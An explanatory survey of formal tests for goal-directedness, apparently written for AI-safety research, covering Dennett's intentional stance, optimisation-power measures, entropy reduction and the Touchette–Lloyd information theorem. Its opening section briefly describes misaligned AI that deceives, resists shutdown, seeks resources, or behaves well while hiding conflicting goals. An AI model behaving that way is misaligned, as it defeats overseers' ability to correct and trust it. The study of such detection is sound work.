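# Entropy-based, causal and behavioural tests for goal-directedness in AI systems

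## What a test for goal-directedness looks for

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome. A commuter walking to the station is highly goal-directed, a falling stone is not goal-directed at all, and people disagree about thermostats and chess programs. People have mostly judged such cases informally. More recently, AI researchers have proposed formal procedures, or detectors, that take data about a system, such as its actions or the outcomes that followed, and return a verdict or a score.

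### Why the question arises for AI

The core of a modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights. Developers choose an objective, such as points in a game, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the network scores well, so developers do not program the network line by line. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that every trained network has a purpose, in the sense that somebody optimised it to do something, but the network itself may or may not pursue a goal. If it does, that goal need not match the purpose.

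Their example is a maze in which every door is red. Training rewards the agent for reaching a door, but reaching something red would have earned the same rewards. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things therefore behave the same way until they are put in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Something similar happened in an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

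Inspecting a network's weights does not settle such cases, because the weights contain no readable statement of the objective. A single neuron often represents many unrelated concepts, which makes networks hard to interpret, according to work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about the internals of neural networks.

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns "misaligned" systems, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as systems with goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. To keep pursuing such a goal, a system might give false information or resist being shut down. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) set out the general argument: a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to acquire resources and preserve itself, because doing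 so helps with almost any objective. The argument does not cover a system that produces alarming text by imitating patterns in its training data, though such a system may do harm in other ways. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Several of the studies had produced deceptive behaviour, but it remained unclear whether the deception was goal-directed or was pattern matching under artificial prompts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) expresses the same doubt, stating that AI systems have shown misaligned goals "insofar as they can be said to have goals at all".

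### Dennett's stances

Most of the formal work starts from the ideas of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined playing chess against a computer and asked how one might predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, one establishes the machine's exact physical state and applies the laws of physics, which would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. From the *design stance*, one assumes that the machine works as its makers designed it and follows the program through. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the machine as a rational agent, works out what information and goals it has, and expects the move that best serves those goals. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance, which left the intentional stance as the only practical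 one. Similarly, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without a theory of mouse brains.

One worry about the strategy of predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires is that it works on anything. Dennett (1981) raised this worry himself in *True Believers*, using the lectern in the lecture room. If we suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we will always be right to predict that it won't move. Dennett answered that this prediction adds nothing, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit. With animals and chess programs, the strategy yields predictions that no other practical method gives. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* explains where this gain comes from. An animal seeks food in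 many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. The goal is what they have in common. Any detector of goal-directedness needs some version of this answer, which in practice means a baseline that the goal-based description has to beat.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) expresses the physical and intentional stances mathematically. It defines a *device* as a system best described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* as one best described by the function it optimises. Newtonian physics describes a thrown stone better than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish doesn't explain the stone's parabolic path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network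 of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose strong moves without looking ahead. Even so, its goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to state, while a mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of arbitrary-looking weights.

Researchers disagree about how far such a verdict depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues accept that it does, and their detector returns a subjective probability, relative to the observer's starting assumptions. Dennett argued instead that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it then predicts is an objective fact. In his example, a Martian physicist who can calculate the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors would still miss something real, namely that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness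 is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. These positions are probably closer than they sound. Once an investigator has chosen the model, the candidate goal and the baseline, the quality of the fit is an objective fact, so the dispute is really about how those choices are made.

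### Describing a goal and having one inside

A system can be usefully described as having a goal without containing one. For Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but the search was done by its designer. They distinguish a system's *behavioural objective*, which a perfect observer would infer from what the system does, from its *mesa-objective*, which its internal search actually uses. Every system, even a lectern, has a behavioural objective, if only the trivial one of doing exactly what it does, but only a system that runs a search has a mesa-objective.

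Dennett's emphasis on this point changed. In 1971 he said that his definition did not credit intentional systems with *really* having beliefs and desires. Ten years later he held that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, but added that for versatile systems this severely constrains what is inside. An engineer could attach a simple thermostat's control mechanism to a water tank or a train to regulate the water level or the train's speed, because nothing in the mechanism is specifically about heat. If it also had a way to see shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it would have hardly any other use. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that the usefulness of ascribing agency to an AI system is at least good evidence that it really is an agent. The standard objection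 is that a system's surface outputs may not reflect any stable internal states that play the role of beliefs.

Behaviour can also hide a system's goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, observe that a system that keeps failing at a task may have the goal but lack the ability, and that a system with misaligned goals may behave well while doing so serves those goals. They argue that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents, and they supplement behavioural tests with probes, which decode information from a network's internal activity. Detectors that rely on outcomes, experimental changes or recorded actions do not examine this activity. They therefore measure goal-directedness only in the behavioural sense, and a high score does not show whether the system represents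 a goal internally.

### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses an example small enough to describe completely. A mouse stands at the centre of a grid, with cheese to its left or right, each with probability ½. The mouse observes the cheese's position (S) and moves (D), and then it either gets the cheese or does not (T). The paper records D as "towards" or "away". Recording it as left or right makes detectors easier to compare, because a mouse that always turns left then has the same D every time. With left/right coding, the mouse gets the cheese exactly when D equals S.

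A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses actions given what it observes. One mouse might always follow the cheese, another might always go left, and a third might head for the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes that the supposed agent prefers, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The cheese-following mouse then averages 1, the always-left mouse averages 0 because it gets the cheese half the time, and the third averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The utility function is part of the observer's hypothesis, and the mouse need not have these numbers in its head.

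*Entropy* measures uncertainty about a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does S. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Some authors use natural logarithms and measure entropy in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats).

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

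I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, for someone who knows Y. The roll of a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Someone who hears whether the number is odd or even still has three possibilities to choose from, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The roll and its parity therefore share exactly 1 bit. The roll and tomorrow's weather share none.

A *causal graph* has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second. The graph for the cheese-following mouse has an arrow S → D because the mouse reacts to where the cheese is. It also has arrows S → T and D → T because success depends on both where the cheese is and how the mouse moves. The graph for the always-left mouse is the same except that it has no arrow S → D.

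An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. An observer who sees the cheese-following mouse go left can infer that the cheese is on the left. But if the observer puts the mouse on the left, its position gives no information about where the cheese is, and its chance of getting the cheese is only ½. The event "D is left" is the same in both cases, and only the causal graph shows why its implications differ.

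### Three kinds of evidence

A detector can draw on the spread of outcomes, on the response to changes in the world, or on the record of actions.

The spread of outcomes measures how far a system narrows the range of final states. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites a definition of this type from the researcher Alex Flint, who counts a piece of the world as an optimising system if it reliably moves towards one of a few target states. In the mouse's world, an investigator would compare the uncertainty at the start, when the cheese may be on either side, with the uncertainty about the final state. The paper also gives an awkward case for this type of definition, a rock that reliably blocks a pipe only because it happens to be the perfect size.

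A test for goal-directedness can check whether a system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. Kenton and colleagues contrast a rock in a pipe, which does not adapt when somebody widens the pipe, with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit and would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The idea is much older than the formalism. In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, James (1918) treated the pursuit of a fixed end by varying means as the mark of a mind. He compared Romeo, who climbs a wall to reach Juliet, with iron filings near a magnet, which press forever against a card covering the magnet even though the way round it is short.

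A version of this test for the mouse could rig the floor so that a step to the left carries it right and a step to the right carries it left, and keep the floor that way for many trials. A mouse whose behaviour depends on getting the cheese will learn to step away from it, while a mouse with a fixed habit of stepping towards the smell will keep failing to reach it.

The record of actions shows whether a supposed goal predicts the system's actions better than chance or a plain rule does. The investigator changes nothing and needs only a list of trials, each giving the cheese's position and the mouse's move. This makes the evidence the easiest to collect, but it covers only the situations that happened to arise. Over five trials, there is a 1 in 32 chance that the cheese is on the left every time, in which case the always-left mouse and the cheese-following mouse leave identical records.

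## Measuring optimisation by how narrow the outcomes are

A mouse that gets the cheese on every trial produces a narrower range of outcomes than one that wanders about. Researchers have proposed several ways to define or measure this narrowing, which most call *optimisation*. The term is broader than goal-directedness and covers any process that pushes the world towards a particular kind of outcome.

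### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a score for how small a target a process has hit. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes, from least to most preferred, and a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimisation takes place. The investigator takes the outcome that occurred, x, and adds up the reference probabilities of all outcomes ranked at least as high, including x itself. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of that sum:

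OP(x) = −log₂ P(a random draw ranks at least as high as x).

Suppose a panel has ten switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the goal we attribute to a process is to turn on as many as possible. One of the 1,024 possible settings has all ten on, so a process that achieves it scores log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Eleven settings have at least nine on, so a process that gets nine on scores log₂ (1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability that a random setting would do at least as well.

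The score for the same final setting, all ten on, changes with the two inputs:

| Ranking | Reference chance that each switch is on | Chance that a random draw does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More on is better | 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Only the first switch matters | 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| More off is better | 0.5 | 1 | 0 bits |
| More on is better | 0.9 | about 1 in 3 | 1.5 bits |
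| More on is better | 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 33.2 bits |

The reference distribution depends on what the observer already knows. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, imagines dropping space probes onto a planet hidden by fog. The probes roll a long way from where they land and gather in clusters, because the ground is covered in craters. An observer who assumed level ground would give this outcome a high score, while one with a map of the craters would expect it and give it a low score. Altair also prefers to score a change rather than a state, by subtracting the starting score from the final one. A panel of ten switches that starts with five on already scores 0.7 bits, so turning them all on adds 9.3 bits.

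According to Yudkowsky, a high score is strong evidence that an optimiser was at work, because the outcome would be very surprising otherwise. A commenter on the post pointed out that if any optimiser would have scored at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though a random process would score as high only once in 1,024 tries. An investigator therefore needs some idea of what an optimiser would have achieved, as well as what would happen by chance.

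The investigator also needs a ranking that was not made up to fit the result. After any thirty coin flips, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly the resulting string of heads and tails, for a score of 30 bits. *Defining optimization* discusses such "trivial" targets and compares them to the claim that any series of choices maximises some utility function. Yudkowsky's answer is that stating the supposed goal and the optimiser's power must shorten the full description of what happens. Spelling out an arbitrary string of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, which cancels the gain. "All heads" is much shorter, but for a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is just as short and doesn't mention a goal. Describing a system in terms of goals becomes useful when an observer can't predict its individual steps but can predict where it will end up.

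### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even when disturbed along the way. This definition requires neither a ranking of outcomes nor a separate optimiser.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce the error. If somebody overwrites the guess with another positive number of moderate size while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if their data were changed like this. A guess of −1 is outside the basin, and the program settles on −1.414 instead.

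A team building a house is also an optimising system, because the builders will rebuild a wall if someone knocks it down. A tree is one as well, since it grows new branches after losing old ones. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because a push moves it into a new orbit and it stays there. Flint also rules out Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside doesn't tend to return.

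A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets the definition, but only weakly. Flint compares it with the same system plus a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If a barrier is built across the slope, the ball on its own gets stuck behind it, whereas a capable robot lifts it over. Flint calls this difference *robustness*, meaning how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. The two systems also differ in *retargetability*. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the valley instead, but no comparably small change would make the ball on its own roll somewhere else.

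Robustness and retargetability are much closer to what people mean by a goal than the narrowness of the outcome is. However, an investigator has to intervene in the system to test for either, because a list of final states isn't enough to establish them. Flint doesn't present the definition of an optimising system as a test for agents. A tree counts as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent, and it has no separate part that does the optimising.

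The researcher Daniel Filan objected to Yudkowsky's approach that someone trying to make money would fail without a liver, so one might have to credit the liver with optimising for money. Flint replies that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, and that asking which organ does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

### Expected utility as description length

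Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects narrow outcomes to the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. The link is a fact about codes. An efficient code uses short strings for common messages and long ones for rare messages, much as Morse code uses one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". In a code designed for a distribution Q, outcome x takes −log₂ Q(x) bits. If outcomes actually follow a different distribution P, the average length is

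E[−log₂ Q(X)] = H(P) + D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

H(P) is the entropy of the outcomes. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits wasted by using a code made for the wrong distribution. It is zero only when P and Q are identical.

We can turn any utility function u over a finite set of outcomes into such a Q by setting Q(x) = 2^u(x)/Z, where Z, the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Preferred outcomes then have high probability and short codes. The code length for x is −log₂ Q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x), and Z is constant, so an agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the average code length. In doing so, it both makes outcomes more predictable and makes their distribution resemble Q.

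In the mouse's world, with a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, Q gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. Four mice then compare as follows:

| Mouse | Expected utility | Entropy of outcome (bits) | Divergence from Q (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the cheese | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Follows it with probability 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
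| Always avoids the cheese | −1 | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

Expected utility and total length add up to 1.32 in every row. The cheese-following and cheese-avoiding mice both have an outcome entropy of zero, although one does as well as possible and the other as badly as possible. We therefore cannot tell from entropy alone what a system is aiming for or whether it is succeeding.

Changing the utilities to +2 and −2 would double every gap between the mice's totals but leave their preferences the same, so the bits in this table don't measure the mouse's power either.

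In the comments on Wentworth's post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a description cannot be shorter than zero bits, while for an agent that wants paperclips there may be no upper limit to how good an outcome can be. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips takes more bits to describe before the agent acts, so the agent can shorten the description by more. Wentworth added that in an infinite world one can still measure how many bits each outcome needs relative to a reference point.

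### Why a fall in entropy is weak evidence of a goal

The simplest detector based on outcomes would measure *entropy reduction*, the entropy of the initial state minus the entropy of the final state, and treat a large reduction as a sign of a goal. This would give many false positives. If a ball starts at any of 64 equally likely spots on the side of a bowl and always settles at the bottom, the entropy of its position falls from 6 bits to 0. The cheese-following mouse removes only 1 bit, because the cheese can start in only two places.

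There are many similar cases in physics. *Defining optimization* notes that most attempts at a definition would count any system that settles into a stable state as an optimiser. One of Yudkowsky's commenters asked about the principle of least action, according to which moving bodies follow paths that minimise a quantity called the action (strictly, paths on which it is stationary). A planet's actual path does this far better than any path a human could guess, so a ranking based on the action would rate planets as extremely good optimisers.

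A reader of Altair's draft suggested that a solar flare would also count as optimisation. Altair agreed, and replied that optimisation is meant to be a weaker notion than agency, which is a special case of it. This is a reasonable defence of a theory of optimisation, but it means that a high optimisation score does not show that an agent is present.

The detector would also miss real goals. In a comment on Wentworth's post, localdeity imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe and an agent that dislikes a random quarter of its states and is equally happy with the rest. Even if the agent avoids every state it dislikes, the entropy falls only to 99.58 bits. The commenter granted that most real preferences are much more restrictive, since very few arrangements of a person's atoms amount to a living person.

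Some agents want to raise entropy. A card dealer who thoroughly shuffles a new pack in factory order raises the entropy of the order from 0 to about 226 bits. A ranking of final orders doesn't capture this aim, because the dealer doesn't prefer any order and only wants the result to be unpredictable. Other agents want to keep things as they are. If a night watchman keeps a painting on the wall, its position is as certain in the morning as in the evening, so entropy doesn't fall.

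One remedy is to compare what happened with what would have happened by default, which *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) calls counterfactual optimisation. The watchman then counts as optimising if the painting would otherwise have been stolen, and the ball rolling downhill doesn't, since balls do that by default. But the result depends on which default is chosen. If the default is a ball on a flat table, the bowl counts as optimising because it gathers the ball at one point, which is the same false positive as before.

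### Whether bits measure optimisation at all

Some critics object to measuring optimisation in bits. A commenter named Toby, for example, compared two tasks, each requiring an output of 10 million bits. In one, neighbouring bits must always differ, which leaves only two correct answers, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the output must be a pleasant-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Far more outputs would qualify, so success scores lower, yet writing a song seems much harder than alternating ones and zeros. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it. It would be harder than the song for someone who tried outputs at random and learned only whether each one passed. On this view, an account of how impressive a solution seems to humans would be more complicated and should be built on top of the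 simpler measure.

Another commenter, Tim, objected that the score depends on the size of the space, which is often arbitrary. Suppose the search is for a program that compresses the human genome, with shorter programs ranked higher. Extending the search from programs under 1 gigabyte to programs under 10 gigabytes adds no better solutions and probably makes the problem no harder, but under a uniform reference distribution it adds about 72 billion bits to the score. Someone in the same thread suggested using a Solomonoff prior, which gives simpler possibilities more weight. The added programs would then count for very little, although the investigator would still have to choose the reference machine that defines simplicity.

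A score based on a single outcome also doesn't measure how secure that outcome is. In another comment on Yudkowsky's post, an AI wants a certain coin not to land heads on its next flip. It vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone. It still scores only about 1 bit, because the coin had an even chance of not landing heads anyway. The AI would rate higher than a lucky flip on Flint's robustness, because it could overcome obstacles that would stop a lucky flip from producing the same outcome.

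*How to measure optimisation power* (2012) argues that the score reflects how hard a solution is to find rather than how good it is. An AI whose solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, would be nothing to fear. Altair holds that a ranking is enough, because the sizes of utilities matter only for choosing between gambles, which measuring optimisation does not require. However, *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) explains that ranks cannot be meaningfully averaged across the moments of a system's history. An investigator can instead use the worst or the middle-ranked moment, but which one to use is another free choice.

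Several of these objections are about difficulty or intelligence. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits of optimisation in any one domain. For detecting goals, the more serious problem is that the ball in the bowl can score higher than the mouse. A possible way to tell them apart comes from physics.

### Where the entropy goes

Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy can fall in part of an isolated system but not in the system as a whole. Daniel C, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, traces this restriction to the reversibility of the basic laws of physics. Two different states of the whole system never turn into the same state, because the later state would then no longer determine the earlier one. When the ball comes to rest, the world therefore still contains information about where it started. Friction has turned the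 ball's energy into heat, and the exact motions of the molecules in the bowl and the air depend on the ball's starting point.

Daniel C lists three ways an optimiser can compensate for a local fall in entropy. A switch that starts out equally likely to be on or off, and so has 1 bit of entropy, can illustrate all three. In each case the switch is certain to end up on.

- **Waste heat.** A spring forces the switch on, whatever its position. The lost bit goes into the surroundings as heat. Yudkowsky used a similar example, in which a switch determines whether the world is saved and the cost of setting it is a single photon of waste heat. Nobody minds the photon. Optimisation is possible because preferences concern some parts of the world and not others.

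- **Memory.** A machine with a blank memory records the position of the switch and flips it if it is off. The switch has lost 1 bit of entropy and the memory has gained 1, so the total is unchanged. Maxwell's demon, a famous thought experiment in physics, works in this way. The demon watches gas molecules approach a small door between two chambers and lets them through in one direction only, until all the gas is on one side. Its memory has to keep a record of where each molecule came from, so it can continue only while it has free space.

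- **Shared information.** The machine's memory already contains a copy of the switch's position. Memory and switch have 1 bit of entropy each, but they share that bit, so their joint entropy is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The machine flips the switch if its memory says "off". The switch now has no entropy and the memory still has 1 bit, so the joint entropy is still 1 bit. Nothing else had to increase, because the machine used up a correlation that already existed.

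These calculations use Shannon entropy, which depends on the observer's probabilities. Daniel C prefers algorithmic entropy, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a state, because it doesn't depend on them.

A detector that includes every part of an isolated system will never find a fall in entropy. It has to draw a boundary around the part supposedly being optimised and look outside it for whatever made the change possible. A spring pushes a switch the same way wherever the switch starts, and a bowl has the same shape wherever the ball starts. A machine with a memory acts differently depending on the starting state. So does a mouse that follows the cheese, whose turn to the left or right shares 1 bit of information with the cheese's position. The turn of a mouse that always goes left shares none.

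The timing of the measurement also matters. Once the machine has done its work, the switch is always on, so an investigator who examines only the end state will find no information shared between the switch's position and the memory. The memory still matches the switch's original position, but only until the machine erases the memory and releases the bit as heat. The investigator therefore needs a record of how the target started and what the system did in response.

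A system can use information without having a goal. The float valve in a toilet cistern responds to the water level, but few people would say that it wants the cistern to be full. A test for the use of information would at least separate the mouse from the ball, and it does not always require access to the system's memory. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on how far a system can reduce entropy without information about the state it is acting on, so a reduction beyond that limit shows that the system had such information.

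## When narrow outcomes prove that a system used information

A policy is *blind* if its actions are independent of the state of the environment, and *sighted* otherwise. Earplugs are like a blind policy because they muffle every sound in the same way. Noise-cancelling headphones are like a sighted policy, since they pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy that cancels it. A blind policy can still be random, as when someone chooses between two actions by tossing a coin.

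Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones both make the sound at the ear quieter, so you can't tell from the quiet alone which one a person is wearing. But if the sound is quieter than any earplug could make it, something must be responding to the noise. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem expresses this reasoning as a calculation about entropy.

### The theorem

Let X be the initial state of the environment, A the system's action and Y the final state. The *dynamics* give the probability of each final state for every combination of initial state and action. The entropy reduction is ΔH = H(X) − H(Y). The *blind baseline*, B, is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy could achieve under any starting distribution. The theorem says that

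ΔH ≤ B + I(X;A),

where I(X;A) is the mutual information between the initial state and the action. Each bit of information about the state therefore allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond the baseline.

An investigator can also apply the theorem in reverse. If a system reduces entropy by ΔH, its actions must share at least ΔH − B bits with the initial state. This quantity is the *certified information*. If it is negative, the theorem does not show that the actions share any information with the initial state. Calculating it requires the distributions of initial and final states and enough knowledge of the dynamics to find B, but not a record of the system's actions.

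The ball in the bowl no longer causes a false positive. Its entropy would fall by the same 6 bits under any policy, including doing nothing, so the baseline is also 6 bits and the certified information is zero.

Touchette and Lloyd stated the theorem in 2000 in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* and derived it from the conservation of entropy in a closed physical system. Their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proves it using only probability theory.

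### The proof

We can sort a long series of trials into groups by the action the system took. In the group with action a, the initial states have the distribution P(x|a). If the policy is sighted, this distribution generally differs from the overall one, because the system chose a more often in some states than in others.

Within the group, however, the action never varies. The final states are distributed exactly as they would be if a blind policy that always took action a had started from P(x|a). The baseline covers every starting distribution, including this one, so entropy within the group cannot have fallen by more than B:

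H(Y|A=a) ≥ H(X|A=a) − B.

Averaging over the groups, weighted by how often each action occurs, gives

H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B.

Someone who doesn't know the action cannot, on average, be less uncertain about the final state than someone who does, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). It follows that

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B = I(X;A) + B.

A sighted policy amounts to a collection of blind policies, each acting on the states for which the system selected it. This selection produces the extra entropy reduction, and mutual information measures the amount of selection.

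An investigator can find B by considering only policies that always take the same action. Touchette and Lloyd proved that choosing among actions at random never reduces entropy more than the best single action does, because uncertainty about the action can only add to uncertainty about the result.

### A guessing game with five-bit strings

*Proof Explained* applies the theorem to a game in which a computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random. A player then enters a string. The output is 00000 if the two strings match, and the computer's string otherwise. The player aims to make the output as predictable as possible.

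A player who sees nothing can do no better than enter the same string every time, say 11111. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, when the computer picks 00000 and when it picks 11111. Each of the other 30 strings still has a probability of 1/32, so the entropy of the output is

(2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5 ≈ 4.94 bits.

Now suppose that the player sees the first few bits of the computer's string, copies them and fills the remaining places with ones. A player who sees two bits will match four of the 32 strings. With 00000 itself, five strings then lead to the output 00000. The other rows of the table follow in the same way:

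| Bits seen | Strings that lead to 00000 | Output entropy | Entropy reduction | Certified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column depends on the blind baseline, which is 1 bit rather than the 0.06 bits in the first row. A fixed guess of 11111 changes 11111 to 00000 and leaves every other string alone, so the starting string can be worked out from the output unless the output is 00000, which leaves two candidates, 00000 and 11111. A fixed guess can therefore destroy at most 1 bit, and it does so if the computer picks only between those two strings, with equal probability.

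The player who sees everything used 5 bits of information, and the theorem proves that it used at least 4. The theorem doesn't prove that the two-bit player used any, because a blind player with a more favourable start could have reduced entropy by more than 0.36 bits. A result of zero is therefore not evidence that a system is blind.

The investigator can certify more information by restricting the initial strings, for example to those that end in 1. The four-bit player then matches every time and reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 0, so the certified information rises from 1.17 bits to 3. The proof applies the baseline only to initial states that can occur, so the investigator can calculate it over these strings alone. They do not include 00000, so a fixed guess no longer merges any states. The baseline is therefore zero, and the theorem certifies all 4 bits.

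Stopping the proof one step early and using H(Y|A) in place of H(Y) also tightens the result. With the original random start, this certifies about 3.06 bits for the four-bit player. But it requires knowing which action went with which final state, and an investigator with records that detailed can probably calculate the mutual information directly.

### Why the baseline covers every start

Comparing the sighted player with a blind player who faces the same starting distribution does not work, although it would be more natural. A harsher version of the game, also from *Proof Explained*, shows why. A correct guess still produces 00000, but a wrong one now replaces the string with a random string other than 00000.

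Suppose the computer picks 11111 or 01111 with equal probability, so the string has 1 bit of entropy. A player who sees the string always matches it and reduces the entropy to zero. A blind player is wrong at least half the time, and the best blind policy leaves an output entropy of about 3.48 bits, an increase of 2.48. If we subtracted one player's result from the other's, we would credit the sighted player with 3.48 bits of information about a string that contained only 1 bit.

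The true baseline in this game is zero. The entropy is zero before and after if the computer always picks the same string and the blind player always enters it, and a blind player can't reduce the entropy however the computer picks. The theorem therefore proves that the player who sees everything used all 5 bits. It proves that the four-bit player used at least 1.52 bits when the computer picks from all 32 strings, and all 4 bits when it picks only from those ending in 1. The test is more sensitive here than in the original game because the environment doesn't help a blind player.

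### Noisy sensors and chaotic systems

Touchette and Lloyd also considered errors in what a system observes. Suppose a controller reads whether a switch is on or off, then flips it or leaves it alone to try to end with it off. Neither action takes both starting positions to the same final position, so the baseline is zero. If the switch is equally likely to start in either position and the controller misreads it one time in ten, it ends off nine times in ten. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, which proves that the controller used at least 0.53 bits of information. This is exactly the amount that the faulty sensor provides.

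The match depends on how often the switch is on at the start. If it starts on only one time in ten, the same controller still leaves it on one time in ten, because of its own errors. The entropy does not fall, so the theorem cannot show that the controller used information, even though its readings still carry 0.21 bits about the switch.

In other systems, a controller must use information just to stop entropy from rising. Touchette and Lloyd used the logistic map as an example, which generates chaotic sequences of numbers by repeatedly replacing x with rx(1 − x). The controller tries to hold x near a target by making small changes to r. Near the target, every available setting of r stretches a small interval of uncertainty about x, on average by a factor of 2^λ per step, where λ > 0. A blind controller can only pick the setting that stretches the interval least.

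A sighted controller needs at least λ bits of information per step to keep the interval from growing, where λ is the smallest value available. If even the gentlest setting doubles the interval, the controller needs at least 1 bit about x at every step. Constant entropy is therefore evidence that the controller used information here, although a 6-bit fall in entropy is not evidence of this in the bowl.

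### A short key with a large effect

Wentworth asked how many extra bits of optimisation a system can gain by observing one bit of its environment. The initial conjecture was that it could gain at most one. To measure optimisation, Wentworth imagined giving the system a randomly chosen goal and asking how much information the outcome carries about that goal. A system that can bring about any of eight outcomes on request has 3 bits of optimisation by this measure.

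Wentworth then found a counterexample. A channel transmits a million-bit message if the sender also enters the correct 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs all zeros. A sender who knows the password can transmit a million bits, while one who has to guess succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts and so transmits about a billionth of a bit on average. Learning 50 bits therefore lets the sender transmit nearly a million more, and a longer message would make the gap arbitrarily large. This is possible because someone has already built the channel so that the 50-bit password controls whether the million-bit message gets through.

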